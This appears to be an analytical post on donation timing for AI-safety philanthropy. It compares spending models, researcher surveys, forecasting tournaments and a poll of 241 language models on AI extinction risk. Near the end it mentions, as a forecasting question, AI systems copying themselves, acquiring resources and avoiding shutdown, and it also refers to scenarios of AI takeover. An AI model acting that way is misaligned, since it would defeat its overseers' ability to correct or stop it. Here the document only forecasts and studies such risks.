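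Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, uses a simpler model for a donor-advised fund (an account holding money already committed to charity) that may be most of what Dickens will ever give. Dickens explicitly assumes that the money no longer matters after the singularity, the point at which runaway AI progress transforms everything. This treats all five outcomes as the same and sets the residual to zero.

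Early gifts have longer to compound, while late gifts benefit from better information. Dickens can't tell which effect is stronger and so would like to give the same amount every year until the singularity. If it were five years away, that would be 20% of the fund a year, and if it were ten years away, 10%. A donor who thinks the two dates equally likely runs half the fund on each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for another five. With a full probability distribution, the amount for year T is

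∫ from T to ∞ of p(t)/t dt

which adds up the yearly payment 1/t for every possible date t that is still ahead, weighted by its probability.

Dickens used a median of seven years until the singularity and tried two distributions. In the log-normal one, the singularity is as likely to take twice the median time as half. The Pareto distribution puts more probability on very late dates, and Dickens set its earliest possible date three years out. Under both, the donor gives about 20% of the starting wealth in the first year and less in each later year, and giving falls faster under the Pareto distribution.

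Seven equal payments would be 14% each. The schedule starts higher because an early singularity raises the yearly payment by more than a late one lowers it. If the singularity were equally likely to come in 3.5 years or in 14, the first payments would be 18%.

Dickens recommends recalculating before every donation, because the fact that transformative AI has not yet arrived changes the forecast. The model leaves out some refinements that did not seem worth the complexity, including a slow takeoff in place of arrival at a single moment. Modeling a slow takeoff would have allowed for money that stays useful after arrival.

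The method can include a residual fairly easily. Ruth thinks 35% of arrivals leave her money useful. If she wanted to spread her giving over 40 years in those futures, at 2.5% a year, she would put 65% of her fund on Dickens's schedule and 35% on the slower one. Her first payment would then be about 14% of the fund instead of 20%. Omar, with his 60% residual, would start at 9.5%.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

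MacAskill takes the argument for saving much further, planning to hold most of the money for the intelligence explosion. But neither his plan to spend 5% by the end of 2029 nor Manifund's 30–50% is as extreme, compared with the models, as their disagreement suggests. The table below covers the 3.4 years from August 2026 to the end of 2029 and ignores investment growth.

| Source | Money after arrival | Part of the fund given by the end of 2029 |
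|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's draft | At its most useful during the explosion | 5% |
| Dickens (2021), median ten years away | Useful if AGI is friendly | 16% |
| Manifund | Much less useful | 30–50% |
| Dickens (2026), median seven years away | Worthless | About 55% |
| Cook and Corlouer, 2030 median | Worthless | 62–77% |

(The figures for the three models apply their yearly rates to this period. The one for Dickens's 2026 model assumes the log-normal version.)

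Manifund's giving is slower than in either model in which money expires, so its position doesn't require a residual of zero. Ruth's mixed schedule, with a 35% residual, would give away just under 40% by the end of 2029, in the middle of Manifund's range.

MacAskill's 5% is much harder to reach by changing the shares. Even if every arrival left money useful, a donor spreading gifts evenly over 40 years would give 8.5% by then, and would have to spread them over almost 70 years to give only 5%. The 5% must therefore rest on a belief that a dollar will do far more good later than it does now.

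According to Forethought, MacAskill gives several reasons for this view. He argues that donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect to multiply their investments 10 to 100 times, because markets haven't priced it in. AI workers could fill jobs at charities and do research on biological defenses, information security, the inner workings of AI systems, or neglected theoretical fields such as population ethics. Relative prices would shift once thinking became cheap, and for a while donors who adapted faster than large institutions could find extraordinary bargains. In October, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) extended the discussion to what money might still do after superintelligence.

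All of this requires a period after AI arrives when money still works, which is the middle state of the three-state model in the last section. Two years might be long enough, if AI workers really can turn a billion dollars into useful projects in a few months. MacAskill's plan can therefore work even if the residual is small, as long as lock-in and the other endings come after a delay, but not if AI's arrival settles everything within weeks.

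Manifund doubts that humans will still have much say in that period. MacAskill suggests that a donor could hand the running of a foundation to an aligned AI. Manifund replies that giving hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems and asking them to solve alignment looks a lot like letting AI take over. It would rather spend while people still hold some power, and use today's AI for the tasks it can already do. The two sides disagree about the shares, and even more about their timing. They could agree on the chance that humans eventually lose control but disagree about whether that happens before or after the best moment to give.

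Donors who assign identical shares can also disagree about saving because their values differ. The central claim of *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) is that improving the quality of the future matters as much as making sure there is one. A donor who agrees might save for a residual of only 10%, while one who thinks survival is nearly all that matters would not save even for a residual of 30%.

Several of Manifund's other reasons don't depend on what happens after arrival. New organizations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, so funding them now creates opportunities for later giving. Donors also need practice, and hardly anyone has gone quickly from giving small sums to giving huge ones; MacKenzie Scott is the only example Manifund offers. Manifund also cites elections, because the winners may be in office during the intelligence explosion, and it puts spending at $20 billion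 for 2026 and probably more for 2028. Denkenberger, a reader of Manifund's reply, added that physical constraints make some work urgent, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear winter and building pilot factories. Denkenberger expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise shortly before AGI, so this work would have to be finished by then.

MacAskill accepts part of this. He would fund the good opportunities that exist now, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he thinks the best use of money today is often to make later giving more effective. Manifund replies that this is nearly the same as ordinary giving, because a grant to a young organization does good now and also helps later giving. MacAskill also worries that his argument fails if large-scale philanthropy depends on learning from the real world one step at a time, which no amount of machine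 thinking could speed up. This is essentially Manifund's point about calendar time, and whether it is true is probably the central factual question between them.

### Returns and other people's money

The claim about returns is the easiest to quantify but also the hardest to be confident about. In a comment on Dickens's 2026 post, OscarD called the investment return a key omission and suggested that 50–100% a year would be a reasonable expectation for funds that bet on AI. He argued that the AI industry and its suppliers are perhaps 3% of the world's capital, and that if they grow to be nearly all of it, their owners gain about thirtyfold. A fund would reach MacAskill's tenfold gain in a little over three years at 100% a year, compared with 47 years at the 5% after inflation that Dickens normally assumes.

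Dickens was unimpressed by funds' strong recent returns because everyone else can see them too, so prices should already reflect them. Stocks that have done especially well over three to five years have also tended to lag the market afterwards. A Manifund reader made a similar complaint about MacAskill, saying that such gains can't be both obvious and available to everybody. That reader owns as much AI stock as possible but still refuses to treat the return as known. This seems right to me for planning, since a giving schedule that works only if the fund grows tenfold is a bet on the stock market.

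Higher growth doesn't always favor waiting. When Cook and Corlouer lowered the growth rate of the money, the best spending rate fell, plausibly because a funder who expects less money later can afford to spend less of it today. Dickens got the opposite result in 2021, after a commenter asked about labor instead of money. With a 20% return on recruiting and training, a median arrival date of 2050 and only 1% of the necessary workforce at the start, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050.

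A crash would hurt most savers at the same time. The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the big safety funders are heavily exposed to AI. If so, a donor whose savings are in something else would hold a larger share of the remaining money after a crash, although another commenter suggested that funding might be worth much less in that world anyway.

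Crowding by other donors is the strongest part of Manifund's case. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion this year, when that would be half of all philanthropic funding, or keep it invested in AI until it grows tenfold. People who are already rich on paper but haven't started giving have enough invested in AI to give another $100 billion a year, and that grows tenfold too. If the donor waits, their $10 billion is a hundredth of the $1 trillion given that year. Everyone's money grows at the same rate, so the donor's share falls only because the others start giving.

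How much this matters depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as total funding grows. Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of total funding. In the example, total funding rises 500-fold and each saved dollar grows to ten, so a dollar given now does 50 times as much good as a dollar saved. If the value of an extra dollar falls only with the square root of total funding, a dollar given now does 2.2 times as much good. If it falls with the cube root, a saved dollar does about a quarter more good than one given now. MacAskill's claim that AI labor will open up vast new uses for money in effect means that the value falls slowly.

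The $100 billion may also be too high. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion, with spending of around 10%, or $40 billion, a year. That cuts the 50-fold advantage to 20-fold. The estimate also depends on the valuations of two companies, and much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. Even so, $400 billion is a hundred times the pool that Cook and Corlouer assumed in 2022, and in their model a funder with only ten times the money spends at a much higher rate.

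*philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, by a writer with colleagues at Forethought, withdraws earlier advice to save and give later, because its writer expects donors to fill many of the best opportunities soon. The change did not depend on a new view of extinction, dictatorship or the future of money. The argument for giving soon is even stronger for a donor of Ruth's size, because MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and $10 million can still pay for a lot of work that nobody else is funding.

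## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

All the shares so far have been invented. A donor who wants real ones can start with the several surveys since 2012 that asked AI researchers about AI's long-run effects. In one question, which has stayed almost the same throughout, respondents assume that highly capable AI exists and divide 100% among five outcomes. This is nearly what Ruth needs, but the outcomes describe how good the future is for humanity, and she wants to know whether her money will still have an effect in it.

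### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a survey from October 2023. The researchers wrote to every author they could reach from six leading AI venues, about 18,500 people, and offered $50 for completing a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) replied.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,704 people assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and gave a probability for each of five overall effects on humanity in the long run. HLMI has to beat human workers at every task, so it is a higher bar than transformative AI.

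| Long-run effect of HLMI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (people soon flourish far more than today) | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (humanity dies out, for example) | 9% | 5% |

The medians add up to 75%, so Ruth can't use them as shares. Each is the middle answer for its own row, so the five together may not match anyone's opinion. The means add up to 100%, and are the probabilities she would hold if she adopted a randomly chosen respondent's view without knowing whose it was.

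A minority with extreme estimates can move a mean a long way. If nine people say 5% and a tenth says 45%, the median is 5% and the mean is 9%, the same as the survey's figures for extremely bad outcomes. In the survey, 38% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

Most respondents were unsure, and few were firmly optimistic or pessimistic. About 64% gave both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes a probability above zero. While 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

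### What the wording does

Each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three used the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
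| Future AI advances causing this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents disagree widely, even though the medians look close together. For the first wording, the middle 90% of answers range from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

The second row contains a logical error. Extinction through losing control of AI got a higher median and mean than extinction caused by AI in any way, but it can't be more probable because it is only one of those ways. The medians were in the same order a year earlier, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offered two possible explanations: chance, since different people had answered each version, and the representativeness heuristic, which makes a specific story feel more believable than a general one. Chance was a plausible explanation in 2022, when only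 about 150 people answered each version. It is less plausible for the 2023 results, because the 3.2-point gap between the means is almost three times its standard error if the answers to the two wordings were equally spread out.

Naming a cause therefore seems to raise the probability that respondents assign. Asking about each of Ruth's five outcomes separately would produce estimates that are too high for this reason, in addition to the arithmetical problem that stand-alone answers add up to too much.

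A bigger puzzle is that the same population gave a mean of 9% to extremely bad outcomes and 16.2% to extinction or disempowerment. The 9% should be the larger number, because it covers every extremely bad outcome and assumes that HLMI exists, while the extinction question leaves open whether such AI ever arrives. Part of the explanation may be that the first question made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so someone who would answer 40% when asked only about extinction might give it less. Some respondents may also consider a permanent loss of human power merely "on balance bad," for instance if they expect the machines to treat people well. The survey results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

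Wording affects the forecasts of arrival even more. Grace and colleagues asked some people when HLMI would be feasible and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, which is nearly the same event. The first group's combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 and the second group's in 2116. These dates imply constant hazards of 2.9% and 0.7% a year, a fourfold difference. Within the HLMI question, the forecast reached 50% in 17 years when people gave a year for each probability, but in 34 years when they gave a probability for each year.

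Another worry is that people who say 5% mean something far smaller. In a study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The low estimates came after examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The survey's lead author replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods (October 2025) that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. It's hard to see why that researcher would type 5, and harder to see why half the sample would type 5 or more. This is a good reply for people with quantitative training. It is less convincing for the many answers of 0% and 1%, which could stand for almost any small probability, but those answers hardly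 affect the mean.

### Concern about dictators

The survey had no question about how likely a permanent dictatorship is. In the closest question, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

The 73% is the share of researchers who were concerned about AI-backed tyranny, and it doesn't show that they think it probable. All of them could put the chance at 2% and be extremely concerned because the result would be so terrible. They could also think it nearly certain, since governments already use AI for surveillance, and consider it a serious but ordinary evil. Grace and colleagues say that the answers can't be used to separate how likely a scenario is from how bad it would be. The scenario also doesn't specify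 permanent rule, so it could include a regime that lasts twenty years, which isn't lock-in.

The five scenarios that worried people most scored 86%, 79%, 73%, 73% and 71%. These add up to 382%, so nobody could turn them into shares. The order is slightly more informative, because authoritarian control came in the top five and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals did not. Ruth can conclude that researchers wouldn't dismiss a lock-in share above zero, but she can't get a number from the order.

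### A decade of the same question

Müller and Bostrom were the first to ask the five-way question, in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is an easier standard to meet than the later definition of HLMI. The table gives mean probabilities from their survey and three later ones.

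| Long-run effect | 2012–13 | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 28% | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The first four rows hardly change. The last row halves, rises by half and falls back again. Its median stayed at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the changes since 2016 came from respondents with high estimates. The proportion who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though ChatGPT appeared and two public letters warned of the dangers of AI between those surveys.

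The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but authors from the original two gave similar answers to everyone else, so the larger pool doesn't seem to explain the fall. Nor does any obvious piece of news. A donor should probably treat five points as the amount by which this number can wander for no good reason. (A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, with a slightly different question, had a median of only 2% for extremely bad.)

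The high figure from 2012–13 has a simpler explanation. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups, and their average combines two very different sets of people:

| Group | Replies | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 6% |
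| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

The first two groups, which supplied two-thirds of the replies, had attended meetings that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted, so they knew who was asking. The other two groups together average about 7%, close to the 2016 and 2023 results, which came from researchers at large. The apparent drop from 18% to 9% is therefore probably due to a change in who answered, and researchers as a whole may not have changed their minds.

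AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. A newer AI Impacts publication, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." Its sample size matches none of the surveys above, so it must describe a later wave. Where its figures differ from those of 2023, they are a better guide for donors, because the 2023 answers are three years old and their forecasts of arrival are especially out of date.

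### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers replied, so the views of the other 85% are unknown, and the results could be skewed if people who fear AI are more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. I think the best check is to look at people who had thought about those effects little or not at all. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People who had thought about the subject a lot gave 9%, either because thinking about it raises the estimate or because worried people think about it more.

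Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average author, but neither group's opinions about risk differed much from those of other respondents. People in Asia were also less likely to reply, and respondents who had graduated there gave a median 10% chance of extinction, twice the median for Europeans and North Americans. A balanced sample might therefore have been a little more pessimistic.

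*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows what happens without such precautions. Before an event at Harvard about AI risk, people who had chosen to attend answered nearly the same extinction question as the researchers. Their mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. Some of the gap may come from the two years between the surveys and from small changes to the question, including answer options that each covered a range of probabilities, but most of it must come from who chose to attend. Superforecasters asked in 2022 about extinction from AI by 2100 gave a much lower estimate, with a median of 0.38%.

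### People who work on the risk

Safety specialists know the arguments better than the average conference author, but they are also more strongly self-selected. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, polled expected attendees. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

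The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine respondents said 70% or more, and their answers account for more than ten percentage points of the mean. The question didn't mention AI, so the figures include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats to humanity. Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not apply the term to a future in which today's kind of human had gone but human preferences still shaped events. Another put extinction below 10% and added a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

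The summit survey has no split by cause, but it did ask where the field should put more or less effort. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on takeovers by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. As a group, they leaned very slightly towards less work on takeovers by AI itself. The 43 make up 73% of respondents, the same share as in the researchers' answer about authoritarian rulers, but neither figure is a probability. A specialist could think AI takeover five times as likely as human takeover and still want the next dollar to go to preventing human takeover, because so many people already work on AI takeover.

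People who dismiss the whole subject aren't invited to such a meeting, which raises the average. One critic complained that widely read memos for the event had promoted human takeover as a priority before attendees were asked about it. The organizers replied that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. Either way, the 34% reflects what committed specialists believe, and it would be a mistake for Ruth to treat it as a better-informed version of the researchers' 16%.

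In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett came closer to splitting the risks. They asked specialists to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say which scenario it had followed. Ruth could use the answers to divide her 15% for catastrophe into parts, which could help her choose between, say, research on controlling AI and work on preventing wars over it. The answers can't show whether 15% is right, and they don't cover the futures without a catastrophe, which make up the other 85%.

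This question assumes a catastrophe, so it matters little whether respondents exaggerate the overall danger. Selection can still bias their answers through the scenarios they know. Specialists have often entered the field because one particular scenario convinced them, and they more readily think of a scenario that colleagues have discussed for years than one nobody has written up.

### Two hundred and forty-one models

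In November 2026 Kauk put the first of the three extinction questions, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, and the headline results use the default setting. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%.

The models also chose the most likely cause from four options. They picked loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, organizational failures in 1%, and malicious use in almost none.

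The agreement among the 241 forecasters is less impressive because they didn't reach their answers independently. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published surveys, and their developers then trained them in similar ways to give measured answers on sensitive subjects. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of the explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may reflect an average of what humans have written.

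A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), 241 models are worth two. Adding another thousand models would still leave them worth two. And an error that all of them share doesn't show up in the spread at all, so the narrow range is no sign of accuracy.

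More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. If price reflects ability, this may be because better models are better at recognizing danger, or just because they retain more of what worried people have written. Until somebody trains a model without the published estimates, Ruth would do best not to count the 10% as independent evidence.

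The 88% calls for the same caution, and its scope is narrower than it seems. The models only had to cover ways that humanity as a whole might die out or lose its power. A dictator who ruled forever with AI police would leave at least one human in charge, so that future may never have come up, and the result is not evidence that lock-in is improbable.

### From the survey's bins to the donor's outcomes

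Only the catastrophe share has a rough counterpart in these surveys. Researchers' mean estimate was 9% on the five-way question and between 14% and 19% on the direct ones. Ruth's 15% falls within this range. With her arrival hazard of 10% a year, a 9% share gives a 6% chance of catastrophe within ten years, a 19% share gives 12%, and the summit's 34% would give 21%.

Even the direct questions only roughly match the catastrophe category. They don't assume that transformative AI arrives, so the catastrophe share given arrival should be somewhat higher than the answers. But their wording also includes disempowering the human species, and some respondents surely had in mind a small group of people ruling everyone else. That outcome belongs under lock-in, so it should be subtracted from the catastrophe share.

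The other four bins are much harder to use. The "extremely good" bin covers more than success. Humanity could flourish while AI safety still needed constant and expensive work, or flourish so completely that savings bought nothing anyone wanted, which is monetary transformation. It could also flourish under a government that had seized the AI companies and Ruth's fund. If AI became perfectly safe but left most people no better off, the outcome would be a success for a safety fund but fall in the survey's "more or less neutral" bin.

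Lock-in, state takeover and monetary transformation have no bins of their own and could turn up in nearly all of them. So could the residual. Here are two ways to translate the same mean answers, both deliberately crude:

| Survey bin | Mean | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | Success | Monetary transformation |
| On balance good | 29% | Residual | Success |
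| More or less neutral | 21% | Residual | State takeover |
| On balance bad | 18% | Lock-in | Lock-in |
| Extremely bad | 9% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| **Residual share** | | **50%** | **0%** |
| **Expected value of $1 saved for ten years** | | **$1.35** | **$0.72** |

The last row uses Ruth's 10% hazard and 7% growth. She should save under the first reading and give the money away under the second, even though both use the same 2,704 answers. The second reading is far-fetched because it assumes that every neutral future begins with a government taking the money, but the survey doesn't rule it out. Better sampling wouldn't help, because the survey question wasn't about money. A question on the prediction platform Metaculus that describes five possible worlds is slightly more useful here.

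The bins also describe where humanity ends up, while a donor needs to know what happens first and how soon. The researchers did give useful estimates of how soon. Grace and her coauthors asked 298 of them how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after HLMI. The median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. Another 282 were asked about machines vastly better than humans at every profession, and their median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Müller and Bostrom had found much the same a decade earlier, with 10% and 75% over the same periods for machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions.

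If these medians are right, and if the events that make money useless have to wait for such a speed-up, a donor has an 80% chance of at least two years after HLMI arrives in which money is still useful. MacAskill's plan to spend during the intelligence explosion needs a period like that. But both conditions are doubtful. By the time machines beat people at every task, including physical ones such as plumbing, they will probably have been doing AI research for years, so much of the speed-up may come before HLMI. A government could also freeze a donor's bank account without a tenfold acceleration of technology.

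## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

The AI researchers in those surveys spent about fifteen minutes on their answers, worked alone, and received no reward for accuracy. In a forecasting tournament, organizers recruit some people for their record of accuracy, have everyone debate and revise their forecasts over months, and reward good forecasts. The best-known one on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants went through four stages, refined their forecasts in teams, and could win prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

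Rewarding forecasters for accuracy about 2100 is hard because few of them will be alive then. For questions beyond 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, but was scored only on the prediction. People who predict others' answers well also tend to forecast short-range questions well, but nobody knows whether they also do better on questions that span decades.

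Hadshar, writing with the Institute, gives these median forecasts. Extinction means AI reduces the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe means it kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
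| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views through discussion over four months.

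The participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. These scores may be weak evidence for the low numbers, because superforecasters beat the experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may simply know each other's opinions.

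Neither question matches the catastrophe outcome in Ruth's list. The extinction question is too narrow because it leaves out futures where people survive but permanently lose all power. The question with the 10% threshold includes disasters from which humanity would recover, and her money would be needed more after one of those than before.

A low-probability risk may also still deserve a donor's next dollar. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one from AI.

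### Assuming that AI arrives

Ruth can't enter 0.38% as a share, because it already allows for the possibility that advanced AI never arrives, or arrives too late to kill anyone by 2100. If AI can cause extinction only after it arrives, then

risk by 2100 = chance of arrival in time × risk given arrival

If two forecasters both put the overall risk at 0.38%, but one is 90% sure that transformative AI will arrive and the other gives it a 10% chance, the first must put the risk given arrival at about 0.4% and the second at 3.8%, nine times as high. If Ruth gives AI a 63% chance of arriving within ten years and accepts the second forecaster's view of the danger, she should multiply 63% by 3.8% to get 2.4%. Multiplying by 0.38% instead would give her 0.24%, which is too low because it discounts twice for the chance that AI doesn't arrive.

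After the tournament, the organizers asked some participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070 or, in a second version, that transformative AI would. AGI meant that cheap AI could fully replace human labor or had transformed the world as profoundly. Transformative AI meant a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous peak. The first row below gives the same participants' forecasts without either assumption.

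| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples, and extending the period by a century then triples it. Because a share has no deadline, the figures for 2200 are closer to what Ruth wants.

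But the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Institute's summary of the tournament, gives median estimates for extinction by 2100 from any cause, with no assumption about AI, of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. These match the second row. The groups of respondents differ somewhat, and many people probably had AI in mind after discussing it for months, but part of the jump may come from the change of question. That change could only have raised the conditional figures, so 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200 are best treated as upper limits on the typical superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

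### Skeptics and worriers

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31, including regular one-on-one calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median probability of AI causing one by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Several worriers lowered their estimates for a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments: politicians had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

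One participant suggested asking about other long-run outcomes, and the answers are more useful to a donor than the main result. In this survey, "powerful AI" means AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Skeptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
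| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 0.01% | 3% |
| Human well-being collapses because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| Nobody has developed powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

The two camps agree about whether powerful AI will exist, but their estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of several hundred. Most discussions of AI risk leave out the outcome in the fifth row, in which people build such AI and then hold it back, either by agreement or because it costs too much. The skeptics gave this outcome a one-in-five chance. Ruth's fund would probably still be useful in that future, unless holding AI back required a government to take over the companies.

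Rosenberg and colleagues also grouped the bad outcomes together: extinction, a population decline of more than half, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Bad outcome from AI | Skeptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

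Over a thousand years the camps nearly agree, at 30% and 40%. That agreement matters less for financial decisions like Ruth's, which depend on the next few decades. Over that period the worriers see almost five times the risk that the skeptics do. Very little of the skeptics' 7.6% is extinction. Money would still have plenty of uses in a world of miserable survivors, so those futures belong in the residual unless a regime is locked in or the savings are gone.

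The camps disagree even more about timing. The median worrier expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. If the skeptics are right, centuries could pass between the arrival of powerful AI and humans losing control of events, long enough for a donor to spend a fund many times over. Displacement isn't necessarily a disaster, though. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it would include people who take the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent them. The same reader largely shared the worriers' views but thought extinction only about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. On that estimate, a question about extinction alone would leave out most of what Ruth calls catastrophe or lock-in.

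The question closest to a forecast of success asked about solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Both camps gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be an in-principle solution that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Such a solution would lower the median worrier's estimate of the risk from 25% to 2% and leave the skeptics' estimate unchanged. Somebody would still have to pay to turn the theory into working systems, so the chance that safety donations become pointless by 2030 is probably below 5%.

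Donors often save because they expect to know more later. Participants tested this by looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the camps closer together. The best was whether the evaluator METR, or a similar group, would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, the answer would close the gap by an expected 1.2 points. Ruth may learn a lot by 2030 about which charities are good, but she can't count on learning her catastrophe share by then.

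### The expert panel since 2025

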